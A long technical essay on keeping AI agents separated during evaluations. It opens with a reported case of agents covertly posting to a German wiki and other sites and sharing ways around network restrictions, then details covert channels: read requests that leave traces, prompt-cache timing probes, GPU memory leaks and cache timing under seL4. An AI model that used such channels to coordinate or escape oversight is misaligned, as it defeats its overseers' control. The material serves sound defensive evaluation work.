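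The researchers had several reasons to attribute the posts to OpenAI. About half of the names suggested a connection with the company, though anyone could have chosen them. About 98.5 percent of the edits came from Microsoft Azure, a cloud service that OpenAI sometimes uses, but so do many other companies. The timing was stronger evidence. On June 21, visitors from OpenAI's own network in San Francisco browsed the wiki the way a person would, and the editing stopped the next day. If those visitors were staff looking into the posts, somebody at OpenAI knew about one message board two weeks before the package store went down.

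OpenAI confirmed on September 5 that the agents were its own. It said it had treated the episode as misalignment, a matter for research publications, rather than as a security incident. Nolan (2026), in *OpenAI’s AI agents secretly used a German wiki website*, adds that the European Commission had received an incident report about the wiki from OpenAI.

It is still unclear how so many agents settled on the same obscure wiki. Willison suggests that they may have learned where to look from training, since they were being trained at the time.

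### Other sites, confirmed and suspected

Within hours of the first report, volunteers began to find similar messages on other sites. Satter and Seetharaman, in *OpenAI’s rogue agents used at least 10 more sites for unauthorized comms*, report that the volunteers searched for strings of text that also appeared on the German wiki, for similar user names, and for work on the same unusual questions, such as cancer rates in Iowa. Six groups of investigators reported different numbers of sites, including 18 and 23, but all those who spoke to Reuters agreed that there were more than ten. Reuters could not verify every claim.

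According to Reuters' *OpenAI acknowledges 'wiki incident' and need for more transparency* (2026), OpenAI's statement referred to "wiki sites" in the plural. But Axios' *Researchers playing rogue AI agent hide-and-seek on the open web*, published the following week, reports that OpenAI had acknowledged only the German wiki. Most of the other finds consisted of a handful of posts, and volunteers had not traced most of the new sites to any company. *OpenAI's rogue AI agents reached at least 12 more websites, researchers say* (Nolan, 2026) and *Wikimedia Foundation* (Greig, 2026) later gave more detail on individual sites. Greig's article covers an investigation by the organisation that runs Wikipedia.

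| Site | What investigators found | Who attributes it to OpenAI's agents |
|---|---|---|
| DSEwiki | About 17,000 posts | OpenAI itself |
| PublicTestWiki, Uncyclopedia, Texteditors.org and others | About 1,000 posts in total | The researchers who found DSEwiki |
| A high-school chemistry wiki | Nearly 30 edits with links for tasks | Outside researchers |
| Text-sharing sites | More than 100 messages about an Iowa cancer task | Outside researchers |
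| A public statistics page at Vanderbilt University | Tens of thousands of logged requests | One outside researcher |
| Wikimedia's shared notepad | Notes about tasks, with no apparent coordination | The Wikimedia Foundation, as "likely" |

As on the shopping pages, agents left notes on Wikimedia sites where others could have read them, but the foundation found no evidence that anyone used its sites to coordinate. Agents on DSEwiki replied to each other and reacted to the moderator's deletions, which is direct evidence that they read the messages.

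### What the read-only rule assumed

According to the researchers who found DSEwiki, OpenAI had probably allowed the agents to read web pages but not to post anything. The web uses separate kinds of request for fetching a page and submitting data, and by convention fetching a page does not change it. Willison thinks that OpenAI's sandbox relied on this convention, but websites don't have to follow it, and some old wikis don't. SiliconANGLE reports that agents also shared ways around the network restrictions themselves.

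An agent can leave traces on a public site just by reading it, even when the site works as its owner intended. The shopping sites created pages from ordinary searches. Vanderbilt's statistics page published a log of the addresses that visitors requested, so the agents' requests made their queries and someone's access key public. Every request sends the server information about what the agent asked for and when, so the rule "may read, may not write" does not prevent an agent from passing information out.

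A web address with 100 freely chosen characters, each one of 64 possibilities, can carry 600 bits. An agent that can only choose which of 1,000 existing pages to visit can still convey about 10 bits if a public counter shows its choice. Both amounts far exceed the 0.01 bits per review that the specification for the two code reviewers allowed. Whether another agent receives the information depends on what the server records and displays, and no evaluator can check that for every server on the web.

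A read-only rule limits which commands an agent may use, but noninterference applies to every command, including reads. An evaluator testing separation on the live web therefore has to treat every request as a write by the agent.

### Checking runs on the live web

Before a run, an evaluator can search the web for the benchmark's questions and for the smaller questions that agents are likely to derive from them. If a page looks like an earlier agent's work, the evaluator can block the site or drop the question. The search takes little effort, but it can create the traces it is meant to find if it reaches a site that turns queries into pages. Using only a search engine's existing listings avoids this problem but misses pages that the engine has not listed. Anthropic found that blocking a list of addresses was not enough to keep leaked material away from its agents.

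Even a careful search can miss many affected sites. Suppose one search finds 18 sites and another finds 23, with 12 in common. The 12 is invented, because the published reports do not give the overlap. The second search has found two-thirds of the sites on the first list, so if the searches are independent, its 23 sites are probably about two-thirds of the total, which would be about 35. The volunteers also worked from the same data, which would make their lists overlap more and the estimate too low.

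During a run, the evaluator can send all traffic through a proxy, a server that relays each request and can record both it and the reply. The evaluator then looks for long, unusual strings that run A sent out and run B later received in a reply, excluding strings that appear in the question or were on the web before run A started. Both the query pages and the wiki messages passed text between runs this way, so this comparison could have caught them. It also works for websites the evaluator has never heard of.

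A proxy has to decrypt encrypted traffic to read it, so its log may contain passwords and private data that need protection. Searching the log for identical strings also misses text that an agent has reworded or encoded. Somebody then has to review what the search finds, and a review can miss cases too, as happened at Anthropic. Its first detection system missed three unintended solutions in its best single-agent BrowseComp run, and in February it had missed three more on another test, Humanity's Last Exam. A log can help the evaluator identify which runs to throw away, but it does not prevent leaks.

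Evaluators can check whether traces affect scores by running the same model on the same questions at two different times. If the traces help, the later score should be higher, but changes to the web or its search engines could also raise it. A better design uses new questions, because other companies' agents may already have searched for the old ones. The evaluator runs a random half of the new questions, waits for search engines to index any traces, and then runs the full set with fresh agents. A higher score on the repeated half than on the other half would suggest that the traces helped.

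This test can detect only large effects unless it uses a great many questions. With 1,266 questions and a success rate of 84 percent, the difference between the two halves has a standard error of about 2.1 percentage points. An effect would have to be about 6 points for the test to have an 80 percent chance of detecting it. Anthropic's corrections were 0.24 points each, so an effect of that size would almost certainly go unnoticed. Checking whether later agents opened pages that earlier queries had created would be more sensitive, because even one such visit is evidence of a leak.

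### Replacing the web with a fixed collection

An evaluator can avoid most of these difficulties by keeping agents off the live web. BrowseComp-Plus, a benchmark from 2025, uses 830 of BrowseComp's questions and gives agents a fixed collection of about 100,000 documents to search. For each question, the collection includes documents that support the answer and others that look relevant but do not support it. Agents' queries go to the evaluator's own search tool, so shopping sites cannot turn them into pages and wikis cannot store them.

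With a fixed collection, the evaluator can also list every document both agents were allowed to see and confirm that both runs had identical copies. On the live web, pages change between requests, so nobody can say exactly what two agents had in common. Later researchers can use the collection to repeat the test under the same conditions, which they cannot do with the web as it was in March 2026.

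A collection of 100,000 documents is less realistic than the web because it is tiny by comparison and its documents were chosen with the questions in mind. Agents do not have to deal with broken pages, new information or sites that block them, and about a third of BrowseComp's questions are missing. The search tool also strongly affects the score. BrowseComp-Plus reports that GPT-5 answered 55.9 percent of the questions correctly with a keyword search, and 70.1 percent with a tool that matches documents by meaning. These scores do not predict how well GPT-5 would do with a commercial search engine.

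A fixed collection of web pages is the better choice for comparing two models or counting repeated runs as independent samples, because the loss of realism affects every run in the same way, while a leak can favour later runs. An evaluator who wants to predict how an agent will perform for users on the live web needs some live runs, but can limit them to a small sample of new questions, ask each question only once, and log all the traffic.

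Recording real web pages and replaying them to later agents can still leak one agent's observations to another. If the recording contains only the pages that agent A requested, agent B can learn what A looked at from which pages load. To prevent this, the evaluator has to choose the pages before the first run, without using the requests of any agent under test.

The search tool can also let agent A's actions affect agent B's results, even when no document has changed. This happens if the tool suggests popular queries, ranks documents by how often agents have opened them, or answers a repeated query faster than a new one. Giving each run a fresh copy of the tool prevents this, but uses more computing and makes the run slower to start.

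## Caches and memory shared between users of a model server

Two agents with separate containers, package stores and search tools can still send their prompts to the same model server. Many of these servers cache part of the work they do on a prompt and reply sooner when the same text comes again. If users share the cache, one user can learn from reply times what another has sent.

### Why a server keeps earlier work

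For each token (word fragment) in a prompt, a language model computes sets of numbers called keys and values, which it uses again when it processes later tokens. Nearly all chat models read from left to right, so a token's keys and values depend only on that token and the ones before it. If two prompts have the same first 5,000 tokens, the keys and values for those tokens are therefore the same in both. A server that stored them in a key-value cache while processing the first prompt can load them for the second and compute only the rest.

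A model has to process the whole prompt before it can produce any output, so reusing cached work shortens the time to first token. OpenAI's *Prompt Caching 201* reports a reduction of up to 80 percent. Agents benefit greatly because they resend their instructions, their tool definitions and everything that has happened so far at every step. In a pricing example from OpenAI, using the same text in ten requests costs 2.15 times as much as processing it once, compared with ten times as much without caching.

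vLLM, a widely used open-source model server, stores keys and values in blocks of 16 tokens. According to vLLM's *Automatic Prefix Caching*, it finds a block by its hash, a short fingerprint computed from the block's contents and the fingerprint of the block before:

key(i) = hash(key(i − 1), tokens in block i)

Because each key includes the previous one, a match has to start at the first token. A prompt with a different first word matches nothing, even if the next 5,000 words are identical. The formula for the keys also does not include the sender's identity. *Governing the KV Cache* (2026) identifies this omission as the root cause of three published attacks on shared caches.

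### What a faster reply gives away

Suppose customer A sends a contract to a model, and customer B sends the same contract a minute later. If B's first token arrives much sooner than it would for a new text of that length, B can infer that somebody else sent the contract recently. The shared cache is then a timing channel, but B can use it only to confirm a guess, because B must already have the text up to the point of interest. That can still be harmful if the text is a standard form and B is guessing what one patient or client wrote in it.

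Most agents cannot time their own model's replies, because the harness receives each reply and passes on only the text. An agent can time them if it has a shell, a clock and permission to call the model server. It may not need the clock to detect cache hits, because OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft all report with each reply how many tokens came from the cache. Two agents that share a cache can use that count as a storage channel, and network noise does not affect it.

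### The audit of 17 providers

Gu, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing Prompt Caching in Language Model APIs*, tested 17 commercial providers in September and October 2024. In each test one user played the victim and another the attacker, though in the simplest tests both were the same account. Every prompt consisted of 5,000 random letters separated by spaces, so there was practically no chance that anybody else had sent a similar one. The researchers asked for a single token of output, which made the total reply time equal to the time to first token. They then collected 250 timings with each of two procedures, in random order:

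    miss: the attacker sends a new random prompt
    hit:  the victim sends a random prompt, once or several times;
          the attacker then sends one with the same first 4,750 tokens

The null hypothesis was that the victim's prompts do not affect how long the attacker waits, so both sets of timings come from the same distribution. This is the probabilistic definition of separation again, with the victim's prompt as the secret input and the attacker's waiting time as the observation.

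To compare the samples, Gu and colleagues used a one-sided Kolmogorov–Smirnov test. Let F(t) be the share of a sample's replies that arrived within t seconds. The test finds the largest gap in the direction that caching would produce:

D = maximum over t of [F_hit(t) − F_miss(t)]

The p-value is the probability of a gap at least as large as the observed gap, D, if the null hypothesis is true. With n timings in each sample, it is roughly exp(−nD²). Gu and colleagues required a p-value below 10⁻⁸, which for 250 timings means a gap of about 0.27. For some time limit, the share of the hit sample that met it had to exceed the share of the miss sample by at least 27 percentage points. When they ran several versions of a test, they used a stricter threshold, which raised the required gap to about 0.28. At the conventional 5 percent level, a gap of 0.11 would have been enough. A strict threshold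 makes sense when a positive result amounts to a public claim that a company's service leaks.

To find out which users shared a cache, the researchers repeated the test with the victim and attacker further apart each time. They moved to the next comparison only if they had detected caching in the previous one.

| What the two prompts shared | Victim and attacker | Models with caching detected |
|---|---|---|
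| Everything | The same user | 9 of 22 |
| First 95 percent | The same user | 9 of 9 |
| First 95 percent | Two users in one organization | 4 of 4 |
| First 95 percent | Users in different organizations, or unrelated users where a provider had no organizations | 7 of 9 |

A single user's cache would produce a difference in the first two rows only, while an organization's cache produces one in the third row but not the fourth. Gu and colleagues found the organization-level pattern for Anthropic's Claude 3 Haiku and OpenAI's GPT-4o mini. This matched both companies' documentation, which is good evidence that the method works.

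Eight of the 17 providers cached prompts, and seven of those shared a cache between unrelated customers: Azure, Deep Infra, Fireworks, Lepton, OpenAI, Perplexity and Replicate. For OpenAI and Azure, the shared cache was for an embedding model, which turns text into a list of numbers, rather than a chat model. The strength of the timing signal varied. On Replicate, each of the 250 cache hits was faster than all 250 misses, which gives the smallest p-value possible with samples of that size.

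Gu and colleagues reported their findings to the providers in October 2024 and gave them at least 60 days before publishing. At least five made changes, such as no longer sharing caches between organizations or correcting their documentation. OpenAI had fixed its embedding model by the time the paper appeared.

The researchers also tried to reconstruct unknown prompts one token at a time, but failed. The cache match ends at the first wrong token, and they could not reliably detect one additional cached token. Repeating a measurement helped little because sending a guess caches it, so the next fast reply may come from the tester's own copy. Other groups have reconstructed prompts, but mostly in controlled environments with much less noise.

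### What a negative result means

Failing to detect a difference is weak evidence that a cache is not shared unless the test could have detected one. Between organizations, the test of OpenAI's embedding model gave a p-value of 0.41 after one request from the victim, 0.20 after five and about 10⁻¹⁹ after 25. The cache was shared in all three cases, but only the last result revealed it. Gu and colleagues suspect that requests went at random to several servers with separate caches, so a single request left a copy in only one of them. If one server in ten has the copy, at most about a tenth of the attacker's requests can hit it, and the true gap D cannot exceed 0.1. A test that needs a gap of 0.28 will almost always miss one that small.

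Because of the order of the comparisons, some of the negative results are stronger evidence than others. For Claude 3 Haiku and GPT-4o mini, the same test had already detected caching within one organization, so it could evidently detect a cache hit, and finding none between organizations is evidence that they did not share a cache. For the 13 models where the test found no caching even for one user, there was no such confirmation that it could detect a hit. DeepSeek was one of these models, and its timing test gave a p-value of 0.75 even though the service reported cache hits in its replies. The reported hits showed that DeepSeek kept a separate cache for each user, which the timings alone could not have established.

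Noise from other users makes cache hits harder to detect by timing. Abu Bakar (2026), in *Characterizing Contention-Induced Reliability Collapse in KV-Cache Timing Side Channels*, measured the timing difference between hits and misses, in units of its own variability, on a vLLM server in everyday use. The difference was 0.78 with no extra load and 0.21 with two background programs sending requests. An auditor would need about 14 times as many timings to detect the smaller difference as reliably. When a cached and an uncached request were compared, the cached one was faster 79 percent of the time without extra load and 63 percent of the time with it. The result under load is still better than chance, and a majority vote over nine independent pairs would be right about 80 percent of the time, so Abu Bakar does not present a busy server as a defence. Two trials on SGLang, another open-source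 server, were inconclusive.

A better measurement may also recover a signal that a simple one misses. In *Where the Savings Go*, Sun and Xiao (2026) timed the requests queued behind the one that hits the cache. Servers process waiting requests in steps, so when one request takes less work, those behind it finish earlier too. On an otherwise idle vLLM server, a hit on 1,024 tokens made all 16 requests behind it finish 68 to 69 milliseconds sooner. Sun and Xiao also replayed real traffic at up to half the server's capacity and used these shifts to tell, from a single attempt, whether a text of 256 tokens or more was in the cache. Their rate of correct detections exceeded their rate of false alarms by at least 98 percentage points. Abu Bakar's figures therefore show how noise affects one way of measuring and do not set a limit on the channel.

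Before testing whether different users share a cache, an auditor should try the test on two requests from the same user that are known to share one. An auditor who then reports "no sharing detected" should also give the smallest difference in response time that the test could have detected under the server's load at the time.

### Two leaks of content

This kind of timing channel comes from a feature working as intended. In two older cases, a fault in shared memory exposed the data itself, so the recipient did not have to guess it.

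On March 20, 2023, some ChatGPT users saw titles from other people's chat histories. OpenAI's *March 20 ChatGPT outage* traces this to redis-py, an open-source library that connected its servers to Redis, a database it used to cache user information. The servers kept a pool of open connections and reused each one for requests from many users. If a server cancelled a request after sending it but before reading the answer, the answer stayed in the connection, and the next request to use that connection could receive it. Usually the data was of the wrong type and caused an error, but when the type matched, the server accepted another user's data as valid.

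A change that OpenAI made at 1 a.m. that day sharply increased the number of cancelled requests, which led to more mix-ups. For nine hours, the fault may have exposed payment details of 1.2 percent of the ChatGPT Plus subscribers active in that period. These included names, email addresses and the last four digits of card numbers, but not full card numbers. OpenAI believed that extremely few people actually had their data seen by someone else. It took ChatGPT offline, fixed the library with its maintainers, and added a check that data from the cache belongs to the user who asked for it.

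A separation test in which two users send ordinary requests and wait for the answers would have missed the fault, which required a cancellation at the wrong moment. Tests of shared services for agents therefore have to include cancelled calls, timeouts and crashes. Agents often cause these, for instance when a harness stops a tool that has run too long.

The second fault was in hardware and its drivers. Graphics processors (GPUs) do most of a model's arithmetic, and each has a small, fast working area called local memory. In January 2024 the security company Trail of Bits disclosed in *LeftoverLocals* that some GPUs did not clear this area between programs. Its test uses two small programs. One repeatedly fills local memory with a known value, called a canary, while the other copies whatever it finds there before writing anything of its own. If the copy contains the canary, the GPU has leaked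 data from one program to the other.

Trail of Bits tested 11 devices from seven manufacturers and found the leak on devices from Apple, Qualcomm and AMD. On one large AMD card, about 5.5 megabytes leaked each time a GPU program ran. A single query to a model with 7 billion parameters ran enough of these programs to leak about 181 megabytes, and the researchers could use this data to reconstruct the model's answer with high precision. Data also leaked between Docker containers, which many agents run in. But the program that read the memory had to be on the same machine, and Trail of Bits thought large cloud companies were unlikely to share GPUs between customers in this way.

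On Arm's devices, the second program found nonzero values but never the canary, so Arm concluded that the values did not come from a leak. The program found only zeros on the Imagination GPU that Trail of Bits tested, but Google later observed the leak on other Imagination GPUs.

By the time of disclosure, Apple had fixed its newest processors, Qualcomm had a patch for some devices and Imagination had released a fix, while AMD was still working on one.

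### Remedies and their cost

Clearing local memory between programs stops a leak like LeftoverLocals if no other program can run before the clearing finishes. One set of drivers for AMD cards cleared the memory with a separate program, but another user's program could run before it. Trail of Bits expected clearing to slow programs somewhat but did not measure the effect. Nvidia's and Intel's GPUs already appeared to clear their local memory, which suggests that manufacturers find the slowdown acceptable.

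The most direct remedy for shared prompt caches is to give each customer a separate cache. A server can do the same within one large cache by adding a salt, an extra value that differs between customers, to the fingerprint of a prompt's first block. Every later fingerprint depends on the first, so identical prompts with different salts share no cache entries. vLLM accepts a salt with each request. The operator has to choose the salt and keep it secret, because a customer who knows another's salt and can set their own to match it can share that customer's cache entries. If agents might look for ways to communicate, the harness should add the salt where they can neither see nor change it.

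vLLM describes this protection as free of any performance cost, which holds for text that only one customer uses. Text that many customers have in common is another matter. Suppose 1,000 customers each send 20 requests that begin with the same 10,000-token manual. With a shared cache the server processes the manual once. With separate caches it does so 1,000 times, and 5 percent of the requests have to wait for it. If each customer sends only one request before the cache expires, separate caches save nothing at all. Gu and colleagues expected the loss to be modest, because unrelated users rarely send prompts with long identical openings. Abu Bakar cites a less favourable measurement from the developers of SafeKV, a research system that separates only the entries it classifies as sensitive. On one large model, fully separate caches increased the time to first token by about 50 percent, and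 SafeKV by about 12 percent. The smaller cost comes with weaker protection, because Sun and Xiao found that in such systems whatever remains shareable can still be detected.

Other designs keep one cache and try to hide the hits. According to *Mirage* (2026), hiding them completely means delaying each hit until it is as slow as the slowest misses, so the cache still saves the provider computation but no longer gives users faster replies. Random delays do not avoid this loss of speed. To make hits hard to detect on an idle server, Sun and Xiao needed average delays of 0.15 to 4.9 seconds per reply. Delays alone would not have hidden the hits in OpenAI's embedding model in 2024, because the embeddings in its fast replies also differed from those in its slow ones in the fourth or fifth decimal place.

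No cache design avoids the trade-off between separation and speed. Separation requires that B's observations have the same distribution whether or not A's text is in the cache. B's waiting time is one of those observations, so its average must also be the same, which means that A's text saves B no time on average. Sun and Xiao prove more generally that permitting a small leak allows only a proportionally small gain. They recommend a separate salt for each group of users who trust one another.

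### What providers and open-source servers do in 2026

The large providers no longer share prompt caches between customers, according to their documentation. They differ in how finely they divide the cache within one customer's account.

| Service | Requests that can share a cache | Way to separate them further |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Those from one organization | A different cache key for each user or agent |
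| Claude, from Anthropic directly | Those from one workspace within an organization | Additional workspaces |
| Claude on Amazon Bedrock | Those from one organization | A second organization |
| OpenAI's models on Microsoft Azure | Those from one Azure subscription | A second subscription |
| vLLM | All requests to the server | A salt |

On February 5, 2026, Anthropic changed the boundary for sharing cached prompts from the organization to the workspace. For Claude models that Google runs, Anthropic's *Prompt caching* gives the boundary as the organization, but Google Cloud's *Prompt caching* gives it as the individual project, which is usually narrower. According to Microsoft's *Prompt caching*, customers cannot turn caching off. Outside vLLM, Weights & Biases' *Prefix caching* describes an optional salt for the company's hosted models, and in August 2025 chang-l (2025) proposed the same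 option for Nvidia's server software, TensorRT-LLM, to guard against theft of prompts.

These boundaries protect companies from one another, but two agents that work for the same team normally share a boundary. So do the customers of a reseller that sends everybody's requests through one account, which Sun and Xiao have seen in practice. In both cases, somebody who knows where the boundary should be has to tell the server. OpenAI recommends separate cache keys for this and says they "help prevent cache-hit probing" between an application's users, but for its newer models it describes the keys mainly as a way to keep cache accounting separate. It also warns that a request billed at the cached price may not have reused any stored work, so a team that relies on the keys should check reply times as well as the reported token counts.

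Cached text also remains after the run that sent it ends. Anthropic keeps it for at least five minutes or an hour, depending on what the customer pays for. OpenAI keeps it for at least 30 minutes or 12 hours for its newer models. An evaluator cannot clear either company's cache by hand before a run, but using a new key or salt for each run has the same effect. If neither is available, the evaluator can put a random string at the start of each run's instructions, so that nothing after it matches an earlier run. Tool definitions come before the instructions and may still match, which is harmless if both agents are meant to have the same tools.

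A cache salt hides what text an agent sent, but not that it sent something. Two agents on one server still compete for the same GPU, so a long prompt from one can delay the reply to the other, whether or not the text is cached. Giving each agent its own server removes this competition but costs much more. If both servers run on one machine, the processor's caches create similar timing channels.

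## The seL4 kernel: a proof of separation and what it leaves out

Programs that share a processor rely on the operating system to keep them apart. Researchers have proved mathematically that seL4, a small operating-system kernel, can do this. Their proof applies to the kernel's actual code, which makes it the strongest example of verified separation, but it does not cover timing.

### What a kernel does

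The kernel is the part of an operating system that has full access to the hardware. It divides memory among programs, controls which program runs next, and handles their requests to use devices or communicate. Ordinary programs, including the commands an agent runs in its shell, can use the hardware only as the kernel allows. An error in the kernel can therefore expose one agent's data to another, even if the software above it is carefully built.

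Linux has tens of millions of lines of code, far too many to prove correct. seL4 is a microkernel: it does only what a kernel must and leaves file systems and device drivers to ordinary programs. It had 8,830 lines of C code at the time of the proof. A program can use a page of memory or send a message only if it holds a capability, a token that names the object and the permitted uses. Programs cannot forge these tokens. When the system starts, a first program hands out the capabilities and then removes itself.

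### What the 2013 proof covers

In the 2013 paper *seL4*, Murray, Matichuk and colleagues proved that the kernel enforces a policy specifying which partitions may pass information to which others. A partition is a group of programs together with their memory and the kernel's records about them, and each separated agent would have its own. The proof assumes that all programs in all partitions are malicious, work together, and know the system's entire code.

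Earlier proofs of separation covered hand-written models of a kernel. For INTEGRITY-178B, a commercial kernel, only an informal argument links the model to the code, so a programming error could break the separation without showing up in the proof. For seL4, an earlier project had spent about 25 person-years proving that the C code does only what a shorter, abstract specification allows. Murray and colleagues proved separation for the specification and used the earlier result to extend the proof to the code. This took about 51 person-months, and a proof-checking program verified every step.

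Murray and colleagues could extend the result to the code only because they chose their definition of separation carefully. A specification may leave a choice open, and the code may then settle that choice based on a secret, as in Clarkson and Schneider's example of a system that always outputs the secret bit. Murray and colleagues' definition forbids any open choice whose outcome a program can observe. They had to make the specification more exact wherever it left such a choice, which accounted for nearly half of the work.

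The theorem takes as input an access policy, which is a graph of what each partition may do to the others, such as read a page of memory or send a notification. Murray and colleagues derive a second graph from it that shows where information may flow. Information may flow from A to B if A can change anything that B can read or that the kernel reveals to B. Suppose A and B are the two code reviewers, and a third partition, V, can read their verdicts to compare them. Information may then flow from A to V and from B to V, but not between A and B or from V to either. A policy can also let A send information to B through a filter but not directly.

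The kernel enforces whatever policy it receives. If the policy lets both agents read and change a package store, they can exchange messages through it and the theorem still holds. Running OpenAI's evaluations on seL4 would not have prevented the first message board, because OpenAI had given the agents permission to write to the store.

The proved property is a form of noninterference called nonleakage. Goguen and Meseguer's definition deletes A's commands and asks whether B sees any difference. On seL4, partitions take turns according to a fixed timetable that all of them may know, so B always knows how many turns A has had. Nonleakage therefore keeps A's turns but changes A's data. Let s and t be two states that the system can reach. Let sources(n, s, B) be B itself and every partition that the policy allows to influence B, directly or through others, over the next n steps. The theorem then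 says:

    if s and t agree on the scheduler's state
    and on everything that the partitions in sources(n, s, B) can read,
    then B can read the same data n steps after s as n steps after t

If the policy doesn't allow A to influence B, A's private data can differ between s and t without affecting B. B can learn that A had a turn but not what A did with it.

Like Rushby's unwinding theorem, the proof checks single steps. If the policy does not let the running partition influence B, an earlier theorem about seL4's access control shows that the step changes nothing B can read. Most of the new work concerned steps where the policy allows a flow. For example, when A sends B a notification, the kernel has to check whether B is waiting for one, and Murray and colleagues had to prove that A cannot learn the result.

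The proof also exposed channels that surprised people who had worked on seL4 for years. The kernel deletes an object when the last capability to it is deleted, so the effect of deleting a capability could depend on whether another partition still held one. Murray and colleagues dealt with this by requiring the first program to store an extra copy of each shared capability where no partition can reach it, so that no partition can delete the last one.

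### What the proof assumes

Several of the assumptions limit how people can build a system on seL4.

| Assumption | Consequence for a system that runs agents |
|---|---|
| Partitions take turns of fixed length | An idle agent's turn cannot go to a busy one |
| The system uses one processor core | Agents never run at the same moment |
| Only the timer may interrupt a program | Device drivers must keep checking whether a device has data |
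| Devices cannot access memory directly | Disks and network cards are slower to use |
| Links between partitions are permanent | Nobody can remove a link while the system runs |
| Partitions do not communicate through outside devices | Shared disks and network services need a separate check |

Murray and colleagues also assumed that the compiler, the processor, the startup code and 450 lines of low-level assembly code were correct. *Comprehensive Formal Verification of an OS Microkernel* (Klein, Andronick and colleagues, 2014) describes a further proof that the kernel's compiled code matches its C code, which removes the need to trust the compiler. The assumption about the processor remains. If somebody adapted seL4 to a processor with extra registers and forgot to clear them between turns, one partition could leave data there for the next, and the proof might still succeed because the kernel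 never reads those registers. Trail of Bits found a similar fault in graphics processors that did not clear their local memory.

### Why timing falls outside the proof

The proof's model has no clock, only a count of timer ticks that every partition may see. It also does not describe how processor caches, which are small, fast memories that hold recently used data, affect speed. When two partitions take turns on a core, one partition's data can displace the other's from the cache. The second partition still reads the correct values, so the theorem holds, but reading them takes longer.

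In *The Last Mile*, Cock, Ge and colleagues (2014) measured how much information could pass between partitions this way. They collected about 2,000 hours of observations on six processors. One program varied its use of the cache in a known way, and they recorded how this affected another program's progress. They used these records to estimate the probability of each observation for each level of cache use, and then the maximum number of bits per second that the channel could carry.

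They also tested two defences. Cache colouring assigns memory so that each partition uses its own part of the main cache. Instruction-based scheduling ends a turn after a fixed number of instructions instead of a fixed time, so that a program cannot use its own progress to measure time. Instruction-based scheduling works only if the program has no other clock, and most agents with network access have one.

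| Processor | Released | No defence (bits per second) | Instruction-based scheduling | Cache colouring |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Freescale iMX.31 | 2005 | 1,400 | 0.1 | 7.1 |
| Intel E6550 | 2007 | 1,500 | 9.5 | 76 |
| TI DM3730 | 2010 | 1,800 | 0.5 | 1.7 |
| Samsung Exynos4412 | 2012 | 2,400 | 400 | 27 |

Both defences worked much better on the simpler processors. On the Exynos4412, the researchers reduced the leak from 27 bits per second to 25 by also clearing the cache of memory addresses at each switch, but they couldn't find the source of the rest. At that rate, a program could leak a 1,024-bit encryption key in about 41 seconds, or 15,000 bits during a ten-minute code review. The specification for the two reviewers allowed 0.01 bits. These are worst-case rates, with one program sending deliberately and another listening.

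A measurement like this cannot show that a channel is closed, because with a limited number of observations, chance differences make even two separate programs appear to leak. Cock and colleagues therefore simulated 1,000 data sets with no leak and compared the measured result with the largest apparent leak among them. On the Exynos4412 with cache colouring, the measured result was 27 bits per second and the largest simulated one was 15, so they concluded that the leak was real.

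They estimated that detecting a leak of 10 bits per second on this processor would take 32,000 observations for each of 32,768 settings. At 3 milliseconds per observation, that is about 36 days of continuous measurement. The time needed is inversely proportional to the size of the leak, so detecting 0.01 bits per second with the same method would take about a century.

### Time protection

Ge, Yarom and colleagues (2019) argued in *Time Protection* that an operating system should protect programs' timing the way it protects their memory. They define time protection as mechanisms that stop one partition's activity from affecting another's speed, and they built it into an experimental version of seL4. This version gives each partition its own part of the larger caches and its own copy of the kernel, because even shared kernel code leaves traces in a cache. At each switch, the kernel clears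 the small caches inside the core and the branch predictor, which predicts which instructions a program will run next. Clearing takes longer if the last partition changed more data, so the kernel waits until a fixed, worst-case time has passed before it starts the next partition. The kernel also blocks interrupts that belong to other partitions.

Ge and colleagues measured, in bits, the average information that a receiver gained from one observation. The last column below gives the highest estimate they would expect by chance if there were no leak.

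| Channel | Before | With time protection | Chance level |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small data cache, Intel | 4.0 | 0.0006 | 0.0006 |
| Second-level cache, Intel | 2.7 | 0.051 | 0.004 |
| Interrupts, Intel | 0.90 | 0.0005 | 0.0007 |
| Small data cache, Arm | 2.0 | 0.030 | 0.040 |
| Length of the switch, Arm | 1.4 | 0.21 | 0.24 |

The only clear leak left was through Intel's second-level cache. Ge and colleagues traced most of it to the prefetcher, which loads data that the processor is likely to need soon. The prefetcher keeps a record of earlier activity that the kernel could clear only by emptying every cache, which is much slower. At 0.051 bits per observation, one observation a second would leak about 30 bits in ten minutes.

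The Arm estimate for the length of the switch is 0.21 bits. This is below the chance level, so it is not evidence of a leak, but a real leak of nearly that size could have gone unnoticed. Some of the timing audits of model servers have the same limitation.

Time protection slowed programs modestly. On a set of standard programs that each had half of the cache, the average slowdown was 3.4 percent on the Intel processor and 1.1 percent on the Arm processor. The worst-affected programs slowed by 11 percent on Intel and 7 percent on Arm. Switching partitions took about 30 microseconds on the Intel processor, compared with 271 if the kernel emptied every cache. With turns of 10 milliseconds, switching therefore used 0.3 percent of the processor's time instead of about 3 percent.

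These results cover partitions that take turns. Programs that run at the same time on different cores also compete for the connections between the processor and memory, and current hardware does not let the kernel strictly divide that capacity. To stop two programs from deliberately communicating, Ge and colleagues had to assume that only one partition runs at a time on the whole machine. For cloud servers, where that would be too expensive, they aimed only to protect a program that leaks by accident from another that spies on it. Time protection on current hardware therefore cannot prevent two agents that run at the same time from deliberately exchanging information.

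### Proving time protection

Predicting exactly how long a modern processor takes to run a program is practically impossible, but members of the seL4 group have proposed a proof that does not require this prediction. The proof treats the running time as an unknown function of all the hardware state that can affect speed. If the kernel divides this state between partitions or resets it at every switch, the running time cannot depend on another partition's data, whatever the function is. In 2023 they published a machine-checked proof of this kind for a general model of an operating system, not for seL4's code.

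Such a proof needs a complete list of the hardware state that affects speed, and manufacturers do not publish one. Ge (2019), in *Principled elimination of microarchitectural timing channels through operating-system enforced time protection*, concludes that the operating system can prevent timing channels if manufacturers give it a way to clear all the shared state. *Systematic Prevention of On-Core Timing Channels by Full Temporal Partitioning* (2022) reports that commonly used instruction sets do not guarantee this. The researchers therefore added a new instruction to an open-source processor design to erase the core's hidden state at each switch.

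In April 2024 time protection was still experimental and not part of the standard seL4 kernel. On its *Time Protection* project page, Trustworthy Systems, the group behind seL4, calls timing channels the last fundamentally unsolved security problem in operating systems.

### Containers, microVMs and separate machines

Agent sandboxes usually run on Linux. A container gives a program a restricted view of files, processes and the network, but all containers on a machine use the same kernel. A microVM is a small virtual machine with its own kernel, and a program on the host imitates the few devices it needs. Some sandboxes use gVisor, in which an ordinary program imitates a kernel and handles most requests itself.

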